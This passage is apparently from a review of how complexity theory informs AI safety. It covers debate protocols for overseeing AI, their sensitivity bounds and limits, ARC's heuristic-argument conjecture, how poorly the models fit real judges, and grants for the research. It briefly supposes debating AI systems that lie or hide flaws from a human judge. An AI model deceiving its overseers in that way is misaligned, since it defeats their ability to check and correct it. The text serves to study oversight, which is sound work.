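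The sensitivity, ρ, is defined so that Bob's guaranteed chance of picking a false claim is 1/ρ, and it can be calculated with a linear program. If claims are split d times before a human judges the last one, a single debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five splits, that probability is one in 1,024, so catching a lie with 99% probability takes about 4,700 repetitions. Checking every branch, with 99 studies at each split, would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

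Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each split, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements. An argument with 100 claims that must all be true has ρ = 100, so the method saves nothing on a long chain of deductions. It suits evidence that accumulates, such as a body of medical studies. To reduce the number of judgements much further, researchers will have to assume something about how people reach them.

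*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) connects debate to older parts of complexity theory. It returns to unlimited debaters and examines how many bits the judge must read. If a circuit with a million gates computes the answer, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a faulty one, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, for that gate's output and two inputs. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits for inputs of length n would show that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The paper gives the best known bound as about 5n. One of its authors is Mario Szegedy, who helped prove the PCP theorem.

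Chen and colleagues prefer to use one AI instead of two debaters, because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. Their protocols let a single AI convince the judge if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers changed. The smaller that fraction, the more answers the judge has to spot-check. Li and colleagues, who disagree with Chen and colleagues about debate, note that within a single split this condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so the two groups' requirements are much the same.

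### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, uses complexity theory to try to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict rare failures that ordinary testing would miss.

Suppose two safety checks each fail on one input in a thousand. A reasonable first estimate is that both fail on one in a million. If someone discovers that the same kind of input defeats both, the estimate rises to one in a thousand. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. Unlike a proof, it assumes that events are independent until someone points out a connection, so new information can overturn it. The review page *Theory* lists five papers on this agenda for 2025.

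ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, from 2025, is a precise version of the question of whether such explanations always exist. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. If a reversible circuit has 30 binary digits of input and output, about a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about a thousand of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extremely unlikely coincidence if none did, unless the circuit's structure explained it.

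The conjecture covers circuits of every size, with 3n digits in place of 30 and n zeros in place of ten. It states that some polynomial-time checker accepts a short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation need not be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept some of the remaining 1%. If P equals NP, the conjecture is true, since the checker could then test for the property directly. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Proving it would show that explanations exist for these circuits, but would not show how to find them or that neural networks have them.

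### How well the models fit real judges and AI systems

The main objection to the debate theorems is that real people and AI systems may not behave as the proofs assume. The theorems treat the human's answers as the truth, so if people reliably believe something false, a debate will reward the AI that agrees with them. The 2023 paper lists mistaken judges as an open problem and says it may overestimate how well the debaters can predict human answers.

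Stability helps a little. With ρ = 4 and five splits, if a judge errs at random on one question in 10,000, those errors make the final conclusion wrong at most about 10% of the time, but at one error in 1,000 there is no useful guarantee.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not present the PSPACE theorem as a prediction about real systems. They left it to experiments to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) makes the theorems one part of a larger argument, which also requires good human answers and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour.

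*How theory can help AI safety* gives a more general reply: a theory can guide design even when its model is rough. Software engineers, for example, avoid n³ algorithms when an n² one is available, without calculating exact running times. Decades of use have justified relying on complexity theory in this way, but debate has been tested far less. In the 2018 paper's one experiment, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two programs debated which six pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal. Li and colleagues cite later studies in which debate helped weaker language models judge stronger ones in some settings, and a system for mathematical reasoning that trained one model to criticize proofs and another to criticize the criticisms. These results suggest that debate can be useful, but they don't test whether an AI could hide a flaw that its opponent cannot find.

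### Who has extended the work

Debate is the best candidate in alignment theory for a result that other researchers build on. Most of the later papers identify a specific fault in an earlier protocol and fix it. Newcomers found an error in a central theorem, repaired it and improved on the result, which is good evidence that outsiders can check the work. They also used a form of sensitivity that was already a standard measure in mainstream complexity theory of how many questions a checker must ask.

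But the debate work is still a short chain of papers by a small group. Irving is an author of four of the five main debate papers since 2018, and Brown-Cohen is an author of all four since 2023. Each advance required a new protocol, which takes much more work than a typical reduction. A new debate theorem also tends to replace the previous one instead of adding another starting point. Calculating the sensitivity of a new kind of argument is the closest thing to a repeatable exercise. If people began to do this for arguments in law or medicine, debate would have something closer to Karp's supply of problems.

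Some funders are trying to bring more people into the field. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving then worked, announced a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, said a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory and other kinds of theory to work on safety, including people new to the subject. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round and chose 60 grantees. The 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

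Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists complexity theory as one of eleven research priorities, alongside subjects such as cognitive science and interpretability. The total therefore overstates the money for complexity theorists, as the NSF's figures for its theory programme did. Unlike the NSF in the 1970s, the Alignment Project is deliberately recruiting theorists to work on a particular problem. Private funders have begun to do the same. Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Li's work on the October 2026 paper.
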